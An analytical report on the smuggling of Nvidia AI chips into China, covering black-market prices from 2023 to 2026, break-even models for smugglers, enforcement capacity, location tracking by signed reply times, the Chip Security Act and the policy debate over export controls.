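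Export licensing may not stop chips from being smuggled through Malaysia. Chinese loan records list a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips and a GB200 server at a data centre in Shanghai. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, says it shipped the racks to Malaysia under an export licence, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*. If those are the same machines, someone diverted hardware that the US government had approved for export.

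Prosecutions cannot yet show whether the arrests of March 2026 led new smugglers to enter the trade. In the three cases with known starting dates, the first arrest or plea came 12 to 34 months after the smuggling began. At that pace, a network that started in June 2026 would come to light between June 2027 and April 2029, if investigators found it at all. If the arrests made chips scarcer, the prices Chinese buyers pay should show it much sooner.

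## Chip prices in China and the losses that would end the trade

At the end of 2025, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 4 million yuan ($570,000) in China. In November 2026, sellers in Shenzhen were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for one, while Americans paid $500,000 to $600,000, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026). *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the Chinese price at five to six times the American one. Chips have evidently become scarce in China, but at these prices a smuggler who still has a supplier could lose most shipments and make a profit on the rest.

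### Prices since 2023

Nobody publishes a price index for smuggled chips, so the table combines quotes that sellers and traders gave reporters. The A100 price comes from *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (Ye, Kirton and Lin, 2023). The H100 server prices come from TweakTown's *China's black market price of NVIDIA's H100 AI GPU has plummeted* and Wccftech's *NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs See 10% Price Drop In Chinese Black Market*. TrendForce's *Rumored Sharp Drop in H100 Server Black Market Prices in China* (2024) dates the fall in server prices to April 2024. TrendForce also gives prices for single H100s, and Notebookcheck gives the premium on the B200. The April 2026 prices for the B300 come from a Reuters report that The Standard published as *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, and the June price comes from Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia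 chips are selling at record prices*.

| Date | Hardware | Price in China | Lawful price elsewhere | Times the lawful price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A100 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 2 |
| Before April 2024 | Server with eight H100s | $420,000 | $280,000 | 1.5 |
| April 2024 | Server with eight H100s | $359,000 | $280,000 | 1.3 |
| Later in 2024 | H100 | $23,000–33,000 | $25,000–30,000 | About 1 |
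| April–July 2025 | Racks of B200s | – | – | 1.5 |
| End of 2025 | Server with eight B300s | $570,000 | $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | Server with eight B300s | $1 million | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | Server with eight B300s | $1.1 million | $550,000 | 2 |
| September 2026 | Server with eight B300s | $2 million | $500,000–600,000 | 3.3–4 |
| November 2026 | Server with eight B300s | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5–6.8 |

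The lawful price used here for June 2026 is the one from April. OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*, which summarises the Financial Times, gives a US price of only about $400,000 for a B300 server. By that figure, a server in China cost 2.75 times the US price in June 2026 and about 1.4 times at the end of 2025. The Post's range fits the higher US price better.

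Markups also vary a lot between deals. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In its list of cases, one broker sold chips worth $180 million for $230 million, a 28 per cent premium, while another doubled the price of a $50 million consignment.

Newer chips also do more work. If a B300 counts as two and a half H100s, like the B200, a server with eight B300s is equivalent to 20 H100s. On that assumption, Chinese buyers paid about $52,000 per H100-equivalent at the 2024 peak, $28,000 at the end of 2025 and $50,000 in April 2026. Computing power therefore cost no more in April 2026 than it had two years earlier, even though the price of a B300 server had nearly doubled since the end of 2025. At the November asking prices, it cost at least $150,000 per H100-equivalent.

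### Enforcement, demand and new chips

The fall in H100 prices in spring 2024 probably had little to do with enforcement. Wccftech reported that sellers were clearing stock before the H200 arrived, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 GPU black market prices drop in China* adds that supply had improved. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* reports that later that year, a server with eight A100s rented for about $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States. Export controls were not making older chips noticeably scarce at that point.

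The H20 restriction of April 2025 gave Chinese companies a reason to turn to smugglers, who sold them B200s at 50 per cent above US prices. But the B200 was new, so there is no earlier price to help estimate how much of that premium the restriction caused. After Washington eased the restriction in July, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall, according to Epoch AI, which could not tell whether demand recovered after Beijing restricted H20 imports. The low B300 premium at the end of 2025 is equally consistent with weak demand and with a plentiful supply of smuggled chips.

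The best evidence that enforcement raised prices comes from spring 2026. Industry sources told Reuters that B300 prices had been climbing since early in the year and rose sharply as the authorities put pressure on the grey market. They linked the scarcity to the March charges against Supermicro's co-founder. Traders told the Financial Times that supplies had shrunk since Washington stepped up its investigations at the end of 2025, and that Taiwan and Malaysia had tightened their controls.

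Demand was also growing. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese AI models' share of worldwide usage rose from 5 per cent to 32 per cent in the year to March 2026, according to The Standard. Several Chinese developers reported that their models were processing six or seven times as much text as in December. Both governments had approved H200 exports, but none had shipped by the end of April, so companies could not count on a legal alternative.

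Worldwide demand explains little of the increase, since the US price of a B300 server rose by only 10 per cent between late 2025 and April 2026 while the Chinese price rose by 75 per cent. It is much harder to tell how much of the increase came from tougher enforcement and how much from growing demand inside China. Older and weaker chips also rose in price. Servers with A100s, a chip from 2020, went from 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation chip, rose from 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000. Arrests abroad do not remove A100s that are already in China. Buyers presumably bid for them because they could not get better chips, because they needed more computing power of any kind, or both.

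The number of chips reaching China would help show whether enforcement or demand raised prices, since enforcement should have reduced it and demand should have increased it. Nobody has published a count for 2026. The traders' accounts suggest that supply fell, but people with stock to sell have a reason to exaggerate scarcity.

The steepest increase came between June and November 2026, when B300 prices almost tripled. Nvidia stopped its licensed sales that autumn, and Washington announced its rule on remote access on 16 November. The price had already reached $2 million by September, so the rule can't explain the whole increase. The rule seems to have made chips easier to find outside China. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s intended for data centres that rent to Chinese companies, and that rental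 prices dipped. Some of those chips could end up with front companies, because they are now worth far more in China than outside it.

### When smuggling stops paying

The break-even formula from the start of the report can also give the share of shipments a smuggler can afford to lose. Let m be the price in China divided by the lawful price elsewhere, and k the cost of handling and risk as a fraction of the lawful price. Smuggling stops paying when losses reach

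s = 1 − (1 + k) / m

If handling and risk cost 10 per cent of the lawful price and buyers pay 1.5 times that price, smugglers break even when they lose about 27 per cent of their chips (1 − 1.1/1.5). If buyers pay twice the lawful price, the break-even loss is 45 per cent.

| Times the lawful price | Costs of 10% | Costs of 30% | Costs of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 27% | 13% | 0% |
| 2 | 45% | 35% | 25% |
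| 3 | 63% | 57% | 50% |
| 5 | 78% | 74% | 70% |

The middle column applies to a smuggler who pays a reseller 20 per cent above the lawful price, plus 10 per cent for handling and risk. Smugglers will probably want more for the risk as losses rise. Suppose handling costs 5 per cent of the lawful price and smugglers want another 1 per cent for each percentage point of losses. The loss rate that would end the trade then falls to 18 per cent when the Chinese price is 1.5 times the lawful price, 32 per cent when it is twice and 66 per cent when it is five times.

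Raising losses to the limit would not necessarily end the trade. Suppose smuggled chips sell for 1.5 times the lawful price and the authorities raise losses to 30 per cent. Some smugglers give up and fewer chips arrive, so buyers bid the price up. Once it reaches 1.57 times the lawful price, the remaining smugglers break even again. To end the trade, the authorities would have to push losses past the limit at the highest price that buyers would pay for a significant number of chips. That limit is 45 per cent if the highest price is twice the lawful one, and almost 80 per cent if it is five times the lawful one.

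By the same formula, if smugglers lose 4 per cent of shipments and their other costs are 10 per cent, they break even at 1.15 times the lawful price. B300 servers cost about that much in China at the end of 2025, so smugglers may have been competing hard enough to sell close to cost. If the price were five times the lawful one and losses were the same, handling and risk would have to cost almost four times as much as the chip itself to explain it. More likely, the few smugglers who can still get chips are making very large profits, much as the price of heroin in Australia rose far more than seizures alone could explain.

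This implies that the recent price increase came mostly from smugglers losing access to chips and from strong demand, and little from seizures. A smuggler who buys a server for $550,000, spends another 10 per cent of that on handling and risk, and sells it for $3 million earns about $2.4 million. Such profits should attract newcomers. If the premium shrinks in 2027 without a change in the rules or in demand, smugglers have probably found new suppliers.

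### How much of the cost reaches the buyer

In RAND's simulation of cocaine smuggling, a 38 per cent rise in smugglers' costs adds only about 4 per cent to the retail price. The effect on chips would probably be larger. If smuggling costs account for the whole premium over the lawful price, the same rise would add 13 per cent to the price of a chip that sells for 1.5 times the lawful price, and 19 per cent to one that sells for twice the lawful price.

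These figures treat the chip's purchase price as fixed, but RAND included the purchase of the cocaine, and of replacements for seized loads, in the smugglers' costs. If a chip smuggler's total spending per delivered chip rose by 38 per cent, the break-even price would rise by the full 38 per cent.

The effect could also be much smaller. If handling and risk cost only 10 per cent of the lawful price and the rest of the premium is profit, a 38 per cent increase in those costs adds less than 4 per cent of the lawful price. Smugglers with a $2.4 million margin on each server could pay that without raising their prices. Extra costs therefore matter most when smugglers compete and margins are thin, as they may have been in late 2025. During a shortage, the authorities can raise the price further only by reducing the number of chips that get through.

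### How many shipments the authorities could stop

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers delivered 280,000 chips in 2025, enough for 35,000 servers. To stop 27 per cent of that flow, the authorities would have to seize about 9,400 servers a year, containing some 75,000 chips. To stop 45 per cent, they would have to seize almost 16,000 servers. In the known American cases, they have intercepted roughly 2,300 chips in all. According to Gerut, agents in the Florida case also kept ten H100 supercomputers from leaving the country, which may add a few dozen more.

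Random inspections would close the gap slowly. Suppose smugglers ship ten servers at a time and inspectors find contraband in 4 per cent of the shipments they open, the US Coast Guard's success rate with boats in the 1980s. Inspectors would have to open about 23,500 shipments a year to seize 9,400 servers. At the 12 per cent rate the Coast Guard achieved with tips, they would have to open about 7,800.

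The Trump administration has requested 1,077 posts and $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, which Gerut reports would double the workforce devoted to export controls. If all of them were inspectors, each would have to open about 22 shipments a year. But many will issue licences or investigate companies, and American officers cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia without the Malaysian government's consent. Some agents may also be unavailable, since Shalev reports that the Commerce Department reassigned some export-control agents to the Commerce Secretary's security detail.

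The 27 per cent target is easier to reach if the authorities can find the largest smugglers. The alleged Supermicro scheme sent some 1,275 servers to China in about three weeks, and seven or eight interceptions of that size would meet the target for the year. Smugglers could split their loads in response, but small front companies have more trouble buying thousands of servers. Nvidia asks large buyers for at least three years of company records and evidence that most of their managers and owners are not Chinese, according to 정 (2026), in *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나*, a Korean account of Financial Times reporting. Megaspeed grew out of the overseas arm of a Chinese games company, so it may have started with an existing record.

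Host governments can search buildings, question staff and hold cargo, and they have become more willing to do so. Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports in 2025, after its imports of advanced processors had risen by more than 3,400 per cent, according to Quartz. Congress has funded export-control officers for Taiwan and Finland. One trader told the Financial Times that loopholes had narrowed and the trade was becoming riskier for middlemen.

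Even an inspection that finds signs of smuggling may not stop it. In late 2024, BIS officials found advanced chips still in their boxes at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia, which they took as a sign that the chips might be bound for China. But a company may lawfully keep hardware in storage, and BIS did not blacklist Megaspeed until two years later.

### Fines and prison

BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the year to May 2026, but little of that came from chip smugglers. The chip-equipment maker Applied Materials accounted for $252 million and the chip-design company Cadence for $95 million. That leaves at most $73 million for all other cases.

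Applied Materials paid a fine of twice the value of the equipment it had shipped. A similar fine could deter chip smugglers if they expected to pay it. If the authorities eventually detect a quarter of smuggled chips, which is Epoch AI's median estimate, and always collect twice the lawful price of those chips, the expected fine is half the lawful price of each chip smuggled. If other costs are 10 per cent of the lawful price, smugglers who sell at 1.5 times that price lose money even if every shipment arrives. At twice the lawful price, they break even if they lose 20 per cent of their shipments, and at five times, if they lose 68 per cent.

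The real deterrent is weaker because a shell company may have no money left by the time it is fined, and its owner may be in China. Prison mainly deters people who live in or want to visit countries that would arrest them. Steven Chang, one of the men charged in the Supermicro case, is still a fugitive. Even smugglers who could be arrested can expect to be paid long before that happens.

### How buyers respond

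The richest companies are often reluctant to buy smuggled chips directly. Sources told Reuters that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear US sanctions. In 2024, Alibaba and ByteDance charged two to four times as much as smaller cloud companies for A100 servers, and a source told the Financial Times that compliance put large companies at a disadvantage. A large company can instead rent from a smaller one that owns smuggled hardware, so some of its money may still reach the smugglers.

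The asking prices look high compared with rents. In April 2026 a B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, or 2.3 million yuan a year. At that rent, an owner who had paid 7 million yuan would recover the price in about three years, not counting electricity and staff. One who had paid $3 million would need more than nine years, by which time the server would be badly outdated. Either rents have risen steeply since April or few customers are paying what Shenzhen's sellers ask.

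No study has measured how much Chinese companies cut their purchases when smuggled chips become more expensive. If they buy half a per cent less for each 1 per cent rise in price, a doubling of the price reduces the quantity sold by about 29 per cent and increases smugglers' revenue by 41 per cent. If they buy 2 per cent less for each 1 per cent rise, the same doubling reduces the quantity by 75 per cent and halves revenue. A company with customers waiting may have little choice but to pay the higher price at first. Later it can rent computing power abroad or switch to Chinese chips. Some of China's largest technology firms were scrambling to get Chinese chips by April, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*.

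Licensed H200s would probably limit the price of smuggled chips more reliably than any of these, but only if both governments let enough through. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that Washington takes 25 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Even if Nvidia passed on the whole charge, an H200 would cost only a third more than the normal price. Few companies would pay a smuggler several times the lawful price for a B300 if they could get enough computing power from licensed H200s.

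## Tracking where chips are installed

Customs officers have to guess which route smugglers will use. Inspectors who check the data centre that bought the chips do not need to, because smuggled chips will be missing from the building whether they left through Thailand or Hong Kong. Smugglers therefore cannot evade these inspections by changing routes. But inspectors can only check buyers they know about, so smugglers may order through companies that nobody checks.

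### How a chip can show where it is

Nvidia's advanced chips each hold a unique secret key, which they can use to sign messages. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how this could reveal a chip's location. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. The signature shows which chip answered, and the reply time limits how far away it can be:

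d ≤ v × (t − p) / 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, v is the signal's speed, t is the time until the reply arrives, and p is the time the chip needs to sign it. The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip.

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore contacts a chip whose owner says it is in southern Malaysia. The reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, 2 of which the chip spent signing it, leaving 4 for the signal to travel there and back. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 28 milliseconds. A smuggler could not get around this by leaving a computer in Malaysia to reply in the chip's place, because that computer would not have the chip's signing key and would have to forward the message to Hong Kong and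 wait.

A fast reply shows that a chip is nearby, but a slow one does not show that it is far away, because the message may have taken a detour or waited at a busy server, or the owner may have delayed the reply to hide the chip's location. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use private fibre to make a chip look closer than it is. This works if the landmark estimates distance from typical internet speeds, which are well below the physical limit. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the chip in the example could be no more than 600 kilometres away.

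The method is less useful near China. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the border, so a chip there would have to reply to a local landmark within about 1.4 milliseconds, plus signing time, to rule out a location in China. Smugglers could also take over a landmark and falsify its measurements, or extract a chip's key and put it in another machine.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. Even the higher figure is about a tenth of the price of the smuggled order for 2,400 H100s. However, a chip can reply only once someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so the landmarks receive no reply from a chip that smugglers divert from a warehouse.

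### Inspections, paperwork and returns

Inspectors can see whether servers are in a building and switched on, but they need to know which servers should be there. BIS has export filings that give combined figures for past shipments, but its record-keeping rules do not generally require buyers to keep inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central register of serial numbers and owners. Without one, officials might not notice that a chip had never reported its location.

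| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Avellar and Grunewald's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Who sold and received the chips | Forgery and hidden owners | Low |
| Visit to the site | Which machines are there that day | Cost, staged equipment | High |
| Live video | The same, without travel | Staged or AI-generated footage | Medium |
| Random return requests | Whether the owner can produce a particular chip | Needs a register and trained staff | High |
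| Reply times | How far away a working chip can be | Cannot see chips before installation | High |

Export-control officials do not yet use return requests or reply times, so those two ratings are predictions.

Under a return request, the owner might have 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. A few requests can expose a large gap. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had left its control, it would have had only a 1 per cent chance of producing all ten chips in a random sample. But a company that had diverted one chip in 20 would pass this test 60 per cent of the time. Honest owners would lose little, since data centres already swap out faulty chips. At one American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of the chips each year.

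A company attestation, a written statement that the chips are where they should be, is cheaper than any of these. A front company will sign one, so it is most useful afterwards, when prosecutors can charge the signer with lying. Lying is harder with inventory software, because it collects data from the machines. If the software also checks digital signatures, non-working copies like those in the Supermicro case would fail the check.

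### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), would require some form of checking. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill argues that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro charges. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. The committee's approval only sent the bill to the full House, though some accounts wrongly describe it as passage by Congress.

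Under the committee's text, the Commerce Secretary would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text defines the term broadly enough to include periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department could therefore choose audits and never require a chip to report its location. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, also objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a company expecting an audit can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. This is a practical concern because the Supermicro group allegedly prepared for two inspections.

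Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that by July lawmakers were trying to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and that Beijing objected. The defence bill is attractive for this purpose because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), but the two chambers still had to agree on a joint text.

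The chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval they needed to join the defence package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of B200-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make advanced chips.

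As of 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include all three bills, but they had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. If the package becomes law in December 2026 with the one-year deadline intact, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the tracking requirement.

### What Nvidia can already do

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But that November Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond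 to requests for comment.

Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is workable, but other evidence supports him. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the reply-time check already works on the H100, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own. The association has a better case if "feasible" means secure against owners determined to cheat, which a working prototype does not show. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that such systems only need to make tampering evident, not impossible. Disabling the tracking would at least give inspectors a reason to visit.

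On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive was due to face Congress, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server data and reply times. Nvidia had previously opposed tighter controls, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

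Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone has bought. Nvidia has given no starting date for the new requirement and has not said whether it applies to older equipment, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026). The announcement also leaves out many potential smugglers, such as shell companies that buy a few servers from a reseller, because they are not neoclouds. Hao Global, for example, told its supplier that its chips were for an American user.

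Honest companies may welcome the software if it helps them get export licences. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt it for that reason. If most lawful buyers adopt it, buyers that refuse will be easier to spot.

### Counting servers and counting drugs

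Supporters of tracking argue that AI hardware is easier to count than other smuggled goods. Ansari notes that training an AI model takes equipment that uses a lot of power, and that computing capacity can be measured. Most smuggled chips are also of a few types from one designer, so a single tracking system could cover nearly all of them. An AI chip keeps its key for as long as it works, whereas cocaine has no serial number and the ephedrine that the DEA tracked disappeared once a laboratory turned it into methamphetamine.

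The weight of servers is a limited obstacle to moving them. The Supermicro group allegedly moved some 166 tonnes of servers in about three weeks. Weight is a greater obstacle when an inspection comes at short notice, because a company with a day's warning would struggle to bring hundreds of servers back into an empty building.

Electricity use gives inspectors another way to check a company's claims. A server with eight H100s uses about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 50,000 H100s would need more than 60 megawatts, not counting cooling. If a company claims to be running that many in a data centre that uses 20 megawatts, most of them are idle or somewhere else. High power use is less informative, because, as Ansari warns, power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. Chips in storage use no power, so this check cannot confirm claims like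 Nvidia's that Megaspeed's missing hardware was in warehouses.

Smuggled chips are hard to track once they are in China. Infrared imaging can detect a large data centre from its heat, but the centre is legal there and gives off the same heat whether its chips were smuggled or licensed. American inspectors cannot walk in and read the serial numbers, so they can count the chips missing from a site in Malaysia much more easily than they can find out where those chips went.

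### What tracking would change

Tracking comes too late for the chips already in China. Some could probably run the tracking software, since the prototype works on the H100, but their owners have no reason to install it. Under the Chip Security Act, chips exported before the Commerce Department's requirement took effect might not be covered either, which would give smugglers up to another year to buy untracked chips.

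Even a tracked chip is hard to recover once it reaches China, and Fleet Intelligence cannot disable it remotely. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Ansari cites an estimate that building comparable controls into the hardware would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Until then, detecting a smuggled chip can only stop the smuggler's later orders.

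Later orders can make up most of what a repeat buyer purchases. If Company-1, the front company in the Supermicro case, bought its servers at a steady pace over two years, a check that exposed it after six months would have come before three-quarters of the purchases and at least nine months before the first arrests.

Tracking is much less effective against a front company that places one order and disappears. Suppliers could reduce this risk by splitting a new customer's first order into batches and sending each batch only after the previous one has reported its location. To get more chips, the front company would then have to install and run real servers, which costs far more than registering a name. Lawful customers would also wait longer for their hardware.

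Investigators could manage false alarms by looking for patterns. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, about 450 of the 100,000 chips now in Fleet Intelligence would stop responding each year because of faults, and power cuts would interrupt others temporarily. These failures should be scattered or brief, so investigators would have reason to visit a site where a thousand chips stopped responding and did not resume.

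Tracking would probably raise the detection rate. Company-1 and Megaspeed, which dominate the known cases, both bought repeatedly and held chips outside the United States, where regular checks would have a good chance of revealing that some were missing. If small shell companies do most of the undetected smuggling, the gain will be smaller, especially if only neoclouds have to take part.

Tracking where chips are installed should also shorten the delay before officials suspect a company, from a year or more to perhaps a few months. Officials may still be slow to act on their suspicions. BIS took about two years to blacklist Megaspeed after its own inspectors found signs of smuggling.

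## What a smaller and dearer supply would achieve

Even with better tracking, some smuggled chips would reach China. Whether a smaller and more expensive supply would count as success depends on what the controls are for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that US policymakers have yet to settle on an end state.

### Whether leaky controls are worth having

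Some analysts see smuggling as a sign that the controls are failing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that fast-growing demand for AI makes the controls hard to enforce, and that treating American chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's national effort to become independent of Western chip technology as a response to the controls, and considers that effort more important than smuggling.

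But the amount of smuggling doesn't show how many chips China would have bought without the controls. According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a deliberately weakened chip, between its introduction in 2024 and its restriction in April 2025. Chinese companies would presumably have spent more on better chips if Nvidia had been free to sell them.

Erich Grunewald, who has studied the trade since 2023, thinks smuggling is a large problem but doesn't conclude that the controls are useless. He and Tim Fist found that smuggling had probably reached a scale that significantly undermined US policy, according to CNAS (2025). Grunewald's *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception* calls for stronger controls, starting with an end to widespread smuggling. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) said that large and efficient smuggling would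 "partly void" the restrictions. Chinese companies still have to spend extra money and time to get chips, and still have difficulty assembling them on a large scale.

Grunewald and Aird expected the extra cost to be fairly small. If smugglers charged only enough to break even, buyers supplied by shell companies would get about 20 per cent less computing power per dollar, and buyers supplied by cloud companies about 3 per cent less. Both estimates were highly uncertain. In November 2026, sellers in Shenzhen were asking five times the American price, which gives a buyer 80 per cent less computing power per dollar. Russia's arms makers could much more easily afford a large markup on cheap components.

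Smuggling also looks small compared with Nvidia's worldwide sales. If the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in 2025 cost $50,000 each, including the servers, they were worth $14 billion. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, so it now takes in $14 billion in about 12 days. A year earlier, that would have taken 25 days. The United States could keep a large lead in total computing power despite smuggling on this scale. But smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, and that share matters more for what Chinese companies can do.

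Other analysts think the stakes are high enough to justify much stricter enforcement. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) says investigators need to establish exactly how many chips went to which data centres. He also wants the United States to require licences worldwide for large exports to untrusted buyers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Chinese companies inside the United States can still buy advanced chips without a licence, and he would end that too.

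McGuire's main example is encryption. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that advances in AI threatened some existing encryption, and told operators of national security systems to switch to stronger methods immediately. McGuire reasons that if China's AI is a year behind, the world has less than a year to complete an overhaul it had expected to take a decade. If China were two years behind, far fewer systems would still be vulnerable when it caught up.

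Each month of delay for Chinese developers gives operators time to protect more systems, which is a good reason to delay them. Enforcement can help without stopping every chip, as long as it slows those developers down. Allowing almost no leakage makes more sense against someone who could do serious harm with a few chips.

### Tracking every chip

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. The main aim is to keep the chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states that might use AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Grunewald and Aird also warn that such groups could adapt a bought or stolen model with relatively few chips.

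Under the proposal, a seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would compare the chips in a building with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would record the hardware between visits. Officials would also check that owners had scrapped old or broken chips, since a smuggler could otherwise declare a working chip broken and sell it.

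Hendrycks and colleagues would add controls to the chips themselves. A chip might need regular signed permission to keep working, or shut down after crossing a border. It might also connect only to chips on an approved list. A smuggler who evaded the other controls could then run a single server, but could not join thousands of chips into a cluster.

The comparison with uranium does not mean that every chip must be kept out of China. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, and they hope China will guard its own chips against theft and resale. They also accept that controls built into chips would reduce the number of working smuggled chips but would not be perfectly secure.

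### Training a model and running one

How much a smuggled chip matters depends on what its owner can do with it. To train a large model, thousands of chips each process part of the data, then combine their corrections to the model before the next step. Fast chips have to wait for slow ones, so engineers prefer identical hardware. The chips also need very fast links. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each correction takes two bytes. A full set of corrections is then two terabytes, which would take almost half an hour to send between two cities over a 10-gigabit connection. A training run can involve many thousands of these exchanges. Engineers can compress the corrections or exchange them less often, but putting all the chips in one place is much simpler.

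Running a finished model, or inference, is easier to divide up than training one. One server, or a small group for the largest models, can answer a user's question without exchanging data with servers elsewhere. A company could buy A100s from one broker and H200s from another, and run them in separate buildings. Small smuggled lots are therefore much more useful for inference than for training a frontier model.

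Scattered servers can do part of the work of training a model. In reinforcement learning, a method developers now use heavily, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. The scattered servers can generate the attempts while a central cluster updates the model.

Owners of smuggled clusters also go without Nvidia's repairs and technical support, a loss that matters more as a cluster grows. Finding spare chips is probably the smaller problem. At the replacement rate Avellar and Grunewald cite from an American supercomputing centre, 25,000 chips would need only about 110 replacements a year, which a broker could supply. It is harder to replace Nvidia's engineers when thousands of chips fail to work together properly.

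CNAS estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1 and 30 per cent of the computing power China added for inference in 2024, and between 1 and 40 per cent of what it added for training. These ranges overlap too much to tell which use benefited more.

Scattered chips could also end up in one place. In an older analysis, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis found that China's largest known clusters were a third the size of the largest American ones. Yet it thought China had enough imported and domestic chips to build the world's largest cluster, and could do so in less than a year if it concentrated its efforts. Smuggled chips of different types would be harder to combine, but a wealthy buyer could collect matching chips from many small sellers.

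### How many chips matter

Grunewald and Aird considered smuggling large enough to matter if it exceeded 25,000 chips a year from Nvidia's two latest generations. They called the figure somewhat arbitrary but gave two reasons for it. According to one estimate, OpenAI had used about that many A100s to train GPT-4. They also expected that many up-to-date chips a year to sustain at least one Chinese AI laboratory for about five years.

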